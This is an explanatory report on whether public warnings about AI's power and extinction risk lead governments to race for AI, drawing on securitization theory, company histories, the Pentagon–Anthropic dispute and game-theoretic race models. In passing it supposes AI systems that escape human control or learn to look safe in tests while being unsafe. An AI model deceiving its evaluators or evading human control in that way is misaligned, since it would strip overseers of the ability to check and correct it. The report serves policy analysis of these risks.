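# Do warnings about AI's power push states to race for it?

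## What a warning about AI claims, and why a state might race

In an AI race, two or more states speed up their work on artificial intelligence because each fears that another will reach a goal first. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. American politicians and company heads already speak of a race with China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

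Over the same years AI researchers, philosophers and some of the same company heads have warned governments that such systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Both the warnings and the race talk assume that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, and critics suspect that governments absorb that claim and overlook the danger. The essayist Ben Landau-Taylor argues that the warnings have sped up the race. The obvious precedent is Albert Einstein's 1939 letter telling Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* makes a narrower charge, that people use "speculative concerns about 'existential risk'" and an unproven story about an arms race to justify rushing military AI into service.

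### Four claims in one warning

In this report, a warning is a public or private statement to decision-makers that a technology could cause catastrophe. Most warnings about advanced AI combine four claims. The first is that people can build it, perhaps soon. The second is that whoever owns it will have great power, possibly a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. The third is that an adversary may get it first. The fourth is that it may harm everyone, including its builder, most often through loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

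Claims about feasibility and strength appear together so often that one name, the power claim, will do for both. The other two claims describe a rival danger, that an adversary gets the technology first, and a shared danger, that the technology harms everyone. Building it yourself looks like a remedy for the first danger but adds to the second. A government that believes a warning in full therefore still has to decide which danger it fears more.

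The claim that AI endangers everyone also depends on the claim that it will be powerful, since a system too weak to matter cannot end civilization. Anyone who argues for the shared danger therefore has to argue for the power as well. But a listener can accept that AI will be powerful and still doubt that it will escape human control.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a 22-word warning signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. It called for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories mentioned only the shared danger, not any country or rival. They did not argue that anyone could build an AI that could cause extinction, or that it would be powerful, but their statement makes sense only if the reader assumes both.

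Some readers took the message as intended. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue* that it appeared in a speech to the European Parliament (by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission). But a defence official reading the same sentence might notice the comparison with nuclear war and reflect that nuclear weapons endanger everybody, yet every great power has them. A sceptical minister might dismiss extinction as science fiction and conclude that the heads of three leading companies have just vouched for the strength of their products.

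Rendall and colleagues expect a good deal of that scepticism. They write that policymakers, having no experience of superintelligence, are likely to dismiss it as fiction and so underestimate the danger of an AI out of control. But this disbelief also weakens the critics' argument, because a minister who doesn't believe in superintelligence rejects the strongest form of the power claim along with the danger. He still has reason to want ordinary AI for the economy and the army, but he knew that without a warning.

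Other warnings state the claim about power openly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote that AI could become the source of economic competitiveness and that a state could use it to dominate its rivals militarily. In the same section, they warned that bids for such dominance would be destabilizing. Dan Hendrycks also directs CAIS, so he is behind both a warning that leaves the power claim unstated and one that states it. If warnings feed a race, one would expect those that state the claim to feed it more.

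### From a threat to humanity to a threat to the nation

In political science, securitization is the process by which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) draw three ingredients from that book: an apparent threat to existence, a sense of urgency, and a readiness to bypass the usual rules. They stress that the threat has to persuade but need not be real. A speaker can also fail to persuade, so a warning is only an attempt at securitization. Whether officials accepted it, and which part they accepted, needs separate evidence.

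In ordinary securitization, the speaker wants to save a state. In macrosecuritization, the speaker wants to save something larger, which for AI means humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the term in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* because scholars of their own school had mostly studied the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups cast one another as friends or enemies. The school expected most securitization to happen at that level because states easily see each other as threats, and a speaker who warns of a danger to the whole system has trouble finding an audience.

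Humanity has no government, so a plea on behalf of the species goes to national officials whose job is to protect only part of it. Governments can also use the language of humanity for their own ends. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book-length study, traces the effects of such language in China's domestic and foreign politics, from the Cold War to climate change.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023 just after completing his doctorate, asked why states so often fail to act on threats to the whole species. His dissertation abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing stories about any such threat. In "humanity securitization" the danger is the technology and the remedy is joint action. In "national securitization" the danger is the other great power and the remedy is strength. Sears found that when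 the national story wins, great powers put their own security ahead of everyone's survival, and that fear of "the Other" then outweighs fear of the threat itself. He named three conditions that tip the balance:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is;
- how much influence, and what interests, the domestic actors have who are pressing a security case on the government;
- what political leaders believe about threats.

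He developed this by studying the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014 onward.

Sears studied only three cases, and the AI case was still under way when he finished. He also defined failure by its result, as a response from states too weak to reduce the danger, so the link from national framing to failure is informative only if the framing can be measured separately from the result. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the atomic bomb, builds on Sears but, in explaining failure, gives more weight to disagreement over whether the threat was existential at all. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for a general audience, adds that rare catastrophes get less attention than they deserve because each generation can leave most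 of the risk to the next. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) judges that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has failed so far, and that existing studies do not convincingly explain why.

If Sears is even roughly right, the critics' argument needs amending. On his account, how leaders interpret a warning depends largely on whether they already fear a rival. Warners can still play a part under his second condition, because they are domestic actors making a security case, as are the people who use their words to make a different one.

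### Why fear of a race can be enough to start one

The political scientist John Herz described this mechanism in 1950 as the security dilemma. Groups that answer to no common authority have to worry about attack. Each gathers power to be safe, and its neighbours, unsure of its purpose, gather power in turn. This can happen even if nobody wants conquest. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is strongest when attacking is easier than defending and observers cannot tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

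Military AI seems hard to tell apart from civilian AI. A data centre that trains a model for hospitals can also train one for target selection, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles. Analysts disagree about whether AI favours the attacker. Some fear that it could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would protect the deterrent even against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

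A warning could do harm by changing how a state sees its position. If its leaders believe they are a year behind in a useful commercial technology, they have an economic problem, but if they are told that the technology confers a decisive advantage, the same gap becomes an emergency. This can happen even if the other side isn't racing. Katzke and Futerman (2025) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for an American superintelligence project depends on the assumption that America's adversaries are racing to build one, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

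Even a leader who believes the power claim has reasons to hold back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one in a general paper on the harms of true information. If secrets leak faster the further ahead a state is, a state with a comfortable lead gains little by racing, because its advances also help its rivals develop more destructive weapons. He suggested that a country already supreme in conventional arms might be foolish to rush to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one. The argument assumes a comfortable lead, so it is of little use to leaders who fear they are behind.

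*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) also supplies the other idea that critics of AI warnings need, the attention hazard. This is the risk that pointing at a danger draws people toward it, even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless avenues to try, and he can learn from a loud public effort to defend against viruses that they are a promising one. Bostrom even allowed that studying risks to human survival might do more harm than good, though he hoped that on balance it does not.

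The idea is a limited argument against AI warnings. Bostrom confined his paper to true information, so an exaggerated claim about AI's power would fall outside the definition, though it might have the same effect. He also thought that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary may take the secrecy as a sign of value. The search argument also weakens with time, because drawing attention to a technology matters most when a government does not know where to look. A government might not have known to look at superintelligence in 2014, but that is hard to believe of any major government after ChatGPT.

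### Three claims of different strength

"Warnings push states to race" can mean three things, and people who argue about it slide between them.

The weakest version of the claim that warnings push states to race is the interest claim, which says that warnings make a government more interested in AI. Officials hold meetings, order reports and ask the intelligence services what the rival is doing. A report that cites a warning is enough to support this claim. The decision claim is that warnings change what a government does, so that it funds a programme or blocks an export when it would otherwise have done so later or not at all. A citation is weak evidence for the decision claim, because officials often collect reasons for what they already want to do.

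The net claim is that the warnings, taking all their effects together, have made the race faster than it would have been without them. Establishing this also requires counting the effects that slow the race, such as safety testing, treaties and spending that a worried legislature withheld. A warning could push one government into a crash programme and still slow the race overall by persuading three others to regulate. The interest claim could therefore be true and the net claim false, which is one reason an anecdote about an excited general is weak evidence for the net claim.

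### What else could have moved them

Governments had reasons to hurry that owe nothing to warnings. One is the rivalry itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, cite America's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had declared the country's "technological predominance" under threat, and China's 2017 plan for AI development. They worried that alarm over China's rise could feed "a growing sense of an AI arms race". They presented that paper in August 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared and the better part of a year before the CAIS statement, so the race talk needed neither. (Earlier warnings could still have contributed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* dates from 2014.)

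Commercial lobbying is another reason a state might race. In 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI policy, and according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the big AI companies thoroughly adopted the language of national security in their replies. Amazon wrote that "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve both the economy and national security. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and slow the country's geopolitical rivals. A firm that wants lighter rules has reason to emphasize the danger from rival countries without mentioning extinction. Anthropic is harder to classify because it lobbied in the same round of comments and also publishes warnings of catastrophe, so one would have to work out which of its messages a given official acted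 on.

A government could also have drawn the power claim from public progress in AI, without reading any warnings. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the world's top player, in May 2017; China's plan came out that July. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and it also set off the warnings of 2023. If one event prompts both warnings and government programmes, the two will rise together even if the warnings had no effect.

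A policy older than a warning cannot be its effect. Internal papers are better evidence than press releases, because officials choose their public reasons to suit an audience. Evidence of contact is more useful than dates. It could be a briefing on a known day, or a phrase from a warning that reappears in an official's speech, as the CAIS phrase did in von der Leyen's. Contact alone supports only the interest claim. For the decision claim, we also want some sign that the official was undecided beforehand or leaning the other way.

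The best evidence would be pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as two governments facing the same rival and the same visible progress, where only one received the warning. Such pairs are rare in history. Sears's cases of atomic energy and biological weapons involve the same two superpowers, but the weapons differed in military usefulness as well as in what scientists said about them. Survey experiments come closer because a researcher can change a single sentence and keep everything else the same, but they ask people who will never have to make the decision.

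## The argument that warnings speed the race, and the replies to it

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at Bismarck Analysis, makes the longest case against those who warn about AI in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He addresses it to two overlapping communities, the Rationalists and the effective altruists. The Rationalists formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to improve human reasoning and believed that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The effective altruists try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the worst dangers. Critics call the alarmed members of both groups "doomers", a name that many of them dislike and that Landau-Taylor says he regrets using.

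Landau-Taylor first argues that the movement helped create the AI laboratories it now fears. For two decades, he says, its members spread the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful, and they meant this as a reason for care. Some of the software entrepreneurs and investors who heard them went on to found or finance DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He compares the movement to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and ended up with coal plants instead.

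Then he turns to governments. The movement now lobbies legislators, and some of its people hold influential jobs. When the essay appeared, Jason Matheny, a long-time effective altruist who had worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, was running the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American military. Landau-Taylor doubts that Washington would regulate AI to a halt if the lobbying convinced it that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. He expects it to pay for military research instead, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a hundred years. Regulation would then move the work from companies to military laboratories, probably with the same researchers.

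He also says that in 2013 he asked two leading Rationalists, one the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky's organization), why they expected a campaign to raise awareness to help, given that it might inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, both already knew the argument and agreed that the campaign could plausibly make things worse, but neither tried to show that the benefits would be larger. This account relies on his memory of private conversations, but several members of the movement have since said much the same in public about those years.

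He thinks the only flaw in the argument he put to them in 2013 was that it was "too grandiose". He and others had imagined safety researchers racing against credible foreign projects, but instead American companies competed for profit. His admission makes the essay harder to use as evidence about states, because the part of the prediction that had come true by 2025 was about firms.

Landau-Taylor bases his claim about states on his rule about the last hundred years, but lists no cases. The Manhattan Project fits the rule. So does the US biological weapons programme, but the United States gave it up after about 25 years, which shows that military funding need not be the last step. Landau-Taylor's argument doesn't require superintelligence, which he sees no good reason to expect soon. His prediction works just as well if officials are wrong to believe in it.

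### Warnings and the founding of the AI companies

Most of the company history is accurate. The philosopher and historian Émile Torres tells it in more detail in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and danger of AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis followed Thiel home after the conference and asked him for money, and Thiel gave $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to fear AGI through Yudkowsky's writing, invested the next year. A decade later Tallinn led the first big funding round for Anthropic.

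The link to OpenAI is less direct. Landau-Taylor traces it to a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded to publicize such dangers. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there, and months later both helped found OpenAI. He adds that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, though Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* dates the grant to 2016. OpenAI already existed by either date, so the grant may have helped it grow but can't explain its founding.

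The participants' own words are better evidence than a list of who met whom. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside mainstream opinion, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic (he went on to suggest a Nobel Peace Prize), so not every word should be taken literally. He was plainer in a May 2015 email to Musk, which came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that humanity almost certainly wouldn't stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to do it first.

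So a warning, or something close to one, did help to start a race between firms. But the founders saw the danger as well as the power, unlike the listeners in the usual story. Legg wrote in 2011, a year after DeepMind began, that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence the year he co-founded OpenAI. They had heard all four claims that warnings combine, and believed them. They decided to build because they also thought that somebody was going to do it anyway and had better be somebody careful. Torres describes the same reasoning among Rationalists and effective altruists generally, along with a high opinion of their own intelligence.

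It is also unclear how much of what DeepMind's founders heard was a warning. Legg took part in an email list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001, and Torres quotes the list's description, which named "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" as a topic. (The singularity is the hypothetical moment when an AI begins to redesign itself and quickly surpasses people.) That topic expresses enthusiasm for AI. Yudkowsky's warnings became better known than his enthusiasm only later, and the critics count the people he recruited with either one.

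Torres goes further and thinks it plausible that there would be no AGI race today without the doomers. The evidence supports a weaker claim. In 2010 almost no investor would fund AGI, so one conference and one rich believer could get a company like DeepMind started earlier. But the race might still have begun by 2023 without DeepMind, because the cheap computing power and the advances in neural networks that made large models possible came from many laboratories, most of which had no interest in the singularity.

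### Whether governments would react as founders did

A founder needs to persuade only himself and one investor, while a government that wants a crash programme needs a budget, a legislature and a department willing to run it. Many of the people involved will never have heard of the singularity or will think it silly. Hassabis and Legg were also on the list of speakers because they already wanted to build AGI, whereas people don't become deputy defence secretaries for that reason.

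Governments also have choices that founders lack. Altman couldn't regulate Google, so if he believed Google would be careless, he could only compete or complain. A government frightened of its own AI companies can license them, inspect them or shut them down, and it can negotiate with other governments. But its rivalries are far more dangerous than a startup's, and its army will ask for whatever the other army is getting. The company evidence shows that "better us than them" is a natural conclusion to draw from a warning, but not how often a state with other options would draw it.

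Members of the movement answered Landau-Taylor online, and one of their replies concedes a good deal. They said the movement mostly kept away from governments until about 2022 because it worried about military use. If that's right, the leaders he spoke to in 2013 took his objection more seriously than he noticed, at least where states were concerned, but applied it to the wrong audience. One respondent wished the movement had not believed this ten years earlier, since it had turned to Silicon Valley instead. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how common it later became for people there to ask whether the American government would "wake up" to AGI, and how the prospect of a decisive advantage would then affect the danger. People who ask this are plainly aware that the government might respond dangerously.

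They also complained that he misdescribes what the lobbying is for. Few of the policy groups campaign for a pause. The groups want companies to disclose what they are building, public money for safety research, preparations for international agreements and, in some cases, measures to slow China's progress. This answers his charge that the movement expects bureaucrats to regulate AI to a standstill. But the measures against China hardly help the defence, because a group that asks Washington to hold China back is describing China as a dangerous rival and telling officials that the lead matters.

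Landau-Taylor and his respondents also disagreed about "buying time". He thinks American institutions are decaying, so a ten-year delay would hand AGI to a less competent government. His respondents said they want the time for technical work on making AI systems safe, which accumulates whatever happens to Congress, though one doubted that a hundred years would be enough. A contributor to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread that borrows the essay's title, thinks Yudkowsky's plans have almost no chance of happening soon. The contributor still saw value in going slowly, because dangerous AI would probably do some limited damage first and people would have longer to react to it.

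One respondent is among the few to estimate the net effect of alerting governments to AI's power. He put spending on AI safety at about $0.1 billion a year and spending on making AI more capable at about $200 billion. A worried government could multiply safety spending many times over, but it could hardly do the same for capabilities spending, which is already a sizeable fraction of the American defence budget. He concluded that even a government that cares about both would speed up safety more than the race. The figures are rough, and the argument assumes that governments add only money. A state in a hurry can also waive safety rules, hand over land and electricity, and classify the research so that outsiders can't check it.

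A 2023 *Nature* editorial had made the charge about states more briefly, arguing that talk of an AI doomsday feeds competition between nations. An obvious reply is that nations would have noticed AI anyway, at the latest once their ministers could use ChatGPT.

But trying a chatbot won't teach a minister that a six-month lead in AI might leave an enemy blind and defenceless, so he has to get that idea from someone else. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, finds it in two widely read pieces of writing. They are an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines AGI giving "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which defence officials worry about such a lead. Perry World House judges that defence thinkers more widely share these fears. If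 so, public progress can explain why a government believes advanced AI is feasible, but its belief in a decisive advantage may owe a lot to people like Aschenbrenner. The writers may instead have picked up the idea from people in defence who were already discussing it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 several critics thought that events had proved them right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about large language models, writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would not let the Pentagon use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. By his account, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, reacted with fury and signed a contract with OpenAI that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* dates Trump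 and Hegseth's formal action against Anthropic to 27 February 2026. Marcus is partisan and describes the quarrel in only a couple of sentences, so his account of who demanded what deserves some caution.

Three days later Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter *Tomorrow's Mess*, offered an explanation, much of which BB (2026) reprinted in *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda*. Mock compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched McDonald's commercials all his life and is now being driven past a McDonald's. For years, Mock argues, the Rationalists and effective altruists insisted that AI was the hinge of history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. These claims worked on Hegseth as advertisements, and he wanted what they advertised. Mock adds that the warners expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments, and never allowed for impulsiveness,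 bad faith or petty rivalry.

Marcus agrees. He also argues that the doomers, by saying language models would soon change the world, gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. Governments then wanted the technology so much that they took it by force.

Neither Marcus nor Mock offers any sign that Hegseth had a warning in mind, such as a briefing or a remark linking one to his demand. Marcus says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's aggression, and Mock reasons from an analogy. Without such evidence, the dispute has a more ordinary explanation. Armed forces dislike it when suppliers tell them how to use what they have bought, whether the product is AI or trucks. The AI of 2026 can also do surveillance and drone work, so a defence secretary could want it for both without ever having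 heard that AI might end the world.

Mock's own description of Hegseth weakens the case further. If Hegseth acts on whims and personal grudges, regardless of evidence, it is odd to explain his conduct by ten years of philosophers' arguments.

The outcome also fits poorly with a belief in decisive advantage. According to Marcus, Hegseth fell out with one leading developer and went to its competitor, as if the two products were much the same. An official who thought that the first country to reach AGI would rule the world would be reluctant to drive away one of the few companies that might get it there. On a reading that suits Mock better, someone who believes that AI will decide the course of history won't accept a private company's veto over it and would sooner break the company. The warnings would then be a cause of a struggle over control, but that is not yet a race, and nothing in Marcus's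 account shows the Pentagon speeding up AI development as a result.

Mock is right about Amodei's vocabulary. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and wonders whether society is mature enough to wield it. A general may read that as a warning or as a reason to acquire the technology.

Marcus and Mock believe that the warners exaggerated, and that officials now want something that doesn't exist. If so, the warnings must bear much of the blame, because the technology alone couldn't have made officials want it. But if the warners were roughly right about what AI would become, officials would have seen it for themselves before long, and the warnings can only have made this happen sooner. Marcus and Mock's argument therefore weakens as AI becomes more capable. Landau-Taylor's doesn't depend on whether the warners were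 right, because it requires only that officials believe in AI's power.

### What a careful warner should say

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wrote about this problem in January 2023, well before the Pentagon dispute. His blog post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, on Cold Takes, advises people who want to spread the word. He imagines someone trying to make a friend care about the danger. The speaker has to begin with AI's power, which is unfortunately easier to understand than the danger. The friend is soon convinced of that power and, without waiting for the rest, sets out to make sure that the people and countries he likes build it first.

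Karnofsky calls this choosing the competition frame, in which the question is who gets AI first, over the caution frame, in which everyone may lose. He says he has seen it happen "in multiple significant instances", but he declines to identify them, so readers can't check them. He worries most about people in national security. He thinks their culture encourages an obsession with staying ahead of other countries and little interest in dangers that all countries share.

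Karnofsky therefore advises against spreading two messages by themselves: that powerful AI is important and may come soon, and that AI is dangerous, without explaining how. The second is a problem because "dangerous" tends to imply powerful. The CAIS statement, published four months later, is close to what he advises against. He would rather people explain, in as much detail as the listener will accept, that an AI could turn on the people who built it and could learn to look safe in tests without being safe. Someone who understands those risks has a reason to go slowly even if their side is ahead. He also prefers conveying messages through long acquaintance to using slogans that spread fast.

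The advice is sensible, but it doesn't address AI company founders like Legg and Altman, who could explain the danger from a misaligned AI as well as anyone and built anyway because they trusted themselves more than the competition. A fuller explanation may help a listener who has misunderstood the danger, but it won't deter one who understands it and thinks he'll be the careful one. Karnofsky's own career shows how respectable the belief in racing carefully is. He has since joined Anthropic, and the podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports his view that the company is managing to race to win while putting safety first.

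Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, is less worried about alarming people. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists ways to slow the technology, including telling the world that AI is becoming seriously dangerous. If enough people come to condemn the work, she expects their disapproval to influence choices about jobs, company policies and national laws. She spends little time on the possibility that listeners will accept that AI is powerful but ignore the danger. In her experience, people grasp the danger easily. She remembers no trouble getting it across to strangers, including many taxi drivers, and says people without a stake in the intellectual debate tend to agree that superintelligent robots sound bad.

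Grace and Karnofsky disagree about whether listeners mainly remember that AI is powerful or that it is dangerous, which could be measured. Part of the disagreement must come from the different listeners they have in mind. Grace was talking to drivers and a makeup artist, while Karnofsky is thinking about officials whose job is to compare their country with others.

Grace also tries to show, with some simple games, that a listener who believes in both the power and the danger often has no reason to race. In the first game, two players each own goods worth ten units, and each may build a weapon for one unit. If only one of them builds, he takes all the other's goods. Building is the best choice whatever the other player does, as in an ordinary arms race. In the second game, which she calls a suicide race, any building destroys everything both players own, so neither has a reason to start.

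Her third game lies between them. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that the world is destroyed, and if it survives, the old rules apply. If neither player builds, neither loses anything. On average, if only one builds, the builder loses one unit and the other loses ten, and if both build, each loses six. So each player does best to copy the other, and it is stable for both to race or for both to refrain.

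Her numbers also show what each half of a warning does. With any chance of destruction under 45%, building always pays. Over 90% it never does, and in between the players do best to copy each other. Now suppose that someone persuades a player that winning alone is worth a hundred units instead of ten, which is roughly what the claim of a decisive advantage amounts to, and change nothing else. Building then pays, whatever the other player does, at any risk below 90%. The wide middle range in which two sensible players could both hold back has gone. A warning that raises the chance of destruction in the listener's mind moves him towards restraint, and one that raises the prize moves him towards building, so a warning that does both could leave him anywhere. (A listener who really believed in extinction would also count it as a loss of far more than ten units, which helps restraint.)

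Grace's games come with a more elaborate spreadsheet model. In one of its settings, the opponent is racing flat out, a misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half the value of your safety work spills over to the other side. The best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety and let the opponent win, because an opponent who is half as careful as you would like is better than winning with no safety. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, but she offers this result as a reason to distrust the instinct that one must race.

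Karnofsky has a similar doubt about races, but for a bleaker reason. According to Wiblin, he rejects the common view that all AI developers would like to slow down but don't dare to. If many developers don't want to slow down, then fear of rivals drives the race less than critics of warnings suppose, and so do the warnings that stoke that fear.

Another reply is that staying silent could be worse. Karnofsky admits one could argue that raising awareness has so far done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI, but he disagrees. He thinks that if nobody had raised the alarm, there might be more time before dangerous AI arrives, but almost nobody would understand the problem or be working on it, which he considers worse. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, accuses the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. A false alarm would waste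 some attention and perhaps lead a few governments to move faster on AI, but if the alarm is true and respectable journals have persuaded everyone to ignore it, the loss could be total.

That comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because if the warnings are true, hurrying governments along also helps bring on the catastrophe. It is also unclear whether silence would have kept governments calm. AI companies would still have told them how powerful their products were, as they do when they want contracts or lighter rules, and if the movement had stayed silent, officials would have heard this only from the sellers.

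## What formal models of technology races predict

If a government believes a warning that AI offers power and poses a shared danger, does it do better to race or to hold back? Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, addresses this kind of question. Strategists have applied it to nuclear deterrence and economists to patent races. Its answers depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses, so it can't settle what governments will do, but it can show which part of a warning matters most.

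### A worked example

This example is the report's own and uses round numbers for simplicity. Two states can each race for a powerful technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth V/2 on average. If one or both race, disaster follows with probability d, and each state then loses 100 instead of receiving the payoffs above.

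A lone racer's expected payoff is then (1 − d)V − 100d. With a prize of V = 100 and a 5% chance of disaster (d = 0.05), that is 95 − 5 = 90. The table shows one state's expected payoff in every case.

| What the two states do | V = 100, d = 5% | V = 100, d = 30% | V = 200, d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, the rival holds | 90 | 40 | 110 |
| It holds, the rival races | −5 | −30 | −30 |
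| Both race | 42.5 | 5 | 40 |

With a 5% risk, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race, and each gets 42.5 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose a warning persuades both governments that the risk is 30%. If the rival holds back, a state gets 50 by holding back and only 40 by racing, so two states that trust each other can both hold back. If the rival races, racing is still better, with a payoff of 5 instead of −30. But if the same warning also persuades them that the prize is worth 200, racing is again the better choice in every case, even though the risk is still 30%.

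As in Grace's games, the outcome depends on whether the warning raises the prize or the risk by more. This is true even though a disaster is far worse than defeat in this model, while in Grace's games it was no worse. With a prize of 100, holding becomes the best reply to a rival who holds once the risk passes 25%. Doubling the prize to 200 raises that threshold to 50%, so it can bring the race back.

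A higher risk also reduces the trust needed for a state to hold. In the middle column, a state should hold only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will hold too. If the risk rises to 50% and the prize stays at 100, being 33% sure is enough. A warning about the shared danger can therefore help even when the two governments still deeply distrust each other.

If a rival is already racing, though, holding back is never the better choice in this example, however high the risk. The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger, so a state that holds back faces the same risk of disaster and gives up its half of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for AGI, in a model whose players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". But a second racer may add danger. If it raised the risk from 30% to more than about 53%, a state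 would do better to stay out even with its rival racing. Two separate programmes, each with a 30% chance of disaster, would together bring the risk to 51%, just below that threshold.

### Racing by cutting safety

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, every competitor must race and chooses only how careful to be. Bova, Müller and Harack set out the model's equations in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

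Each competitor has a random capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that the world avoids disaster. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster, and at 1 the two are equally bad.

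When competitors know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner picks a safety of 0.3, so disaster follows 70% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.75, and once enmity is no greater than the lead, the winner is perfectly safe. More competitors also raise the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average risk of disaster is 83% with two competitors and 92% with five.

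Enmity is the ratio of how bad a rival's victory would be to how bad a disaster would be, so the two parts of a warning have opposite effects on it. A government that comes to see disaster as extinction will find a rival's victory less terrible by comparison, and enmity falls. A government that learns that the loser will have to obey the winner forever will put enmity close to 1. Enmity is probably higher between states than between firms, since a firm that loses a market goes bankrupt, while a state that loses this race might lose its independence.

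Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that competitors who know more about their position can run a higher risk of disaster. In the formula, this happens because a competitor who learns that the race is close has only a tiny lead to give up for safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager extended the analysis to rivalry between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study that cites them, gives its main result in its title.

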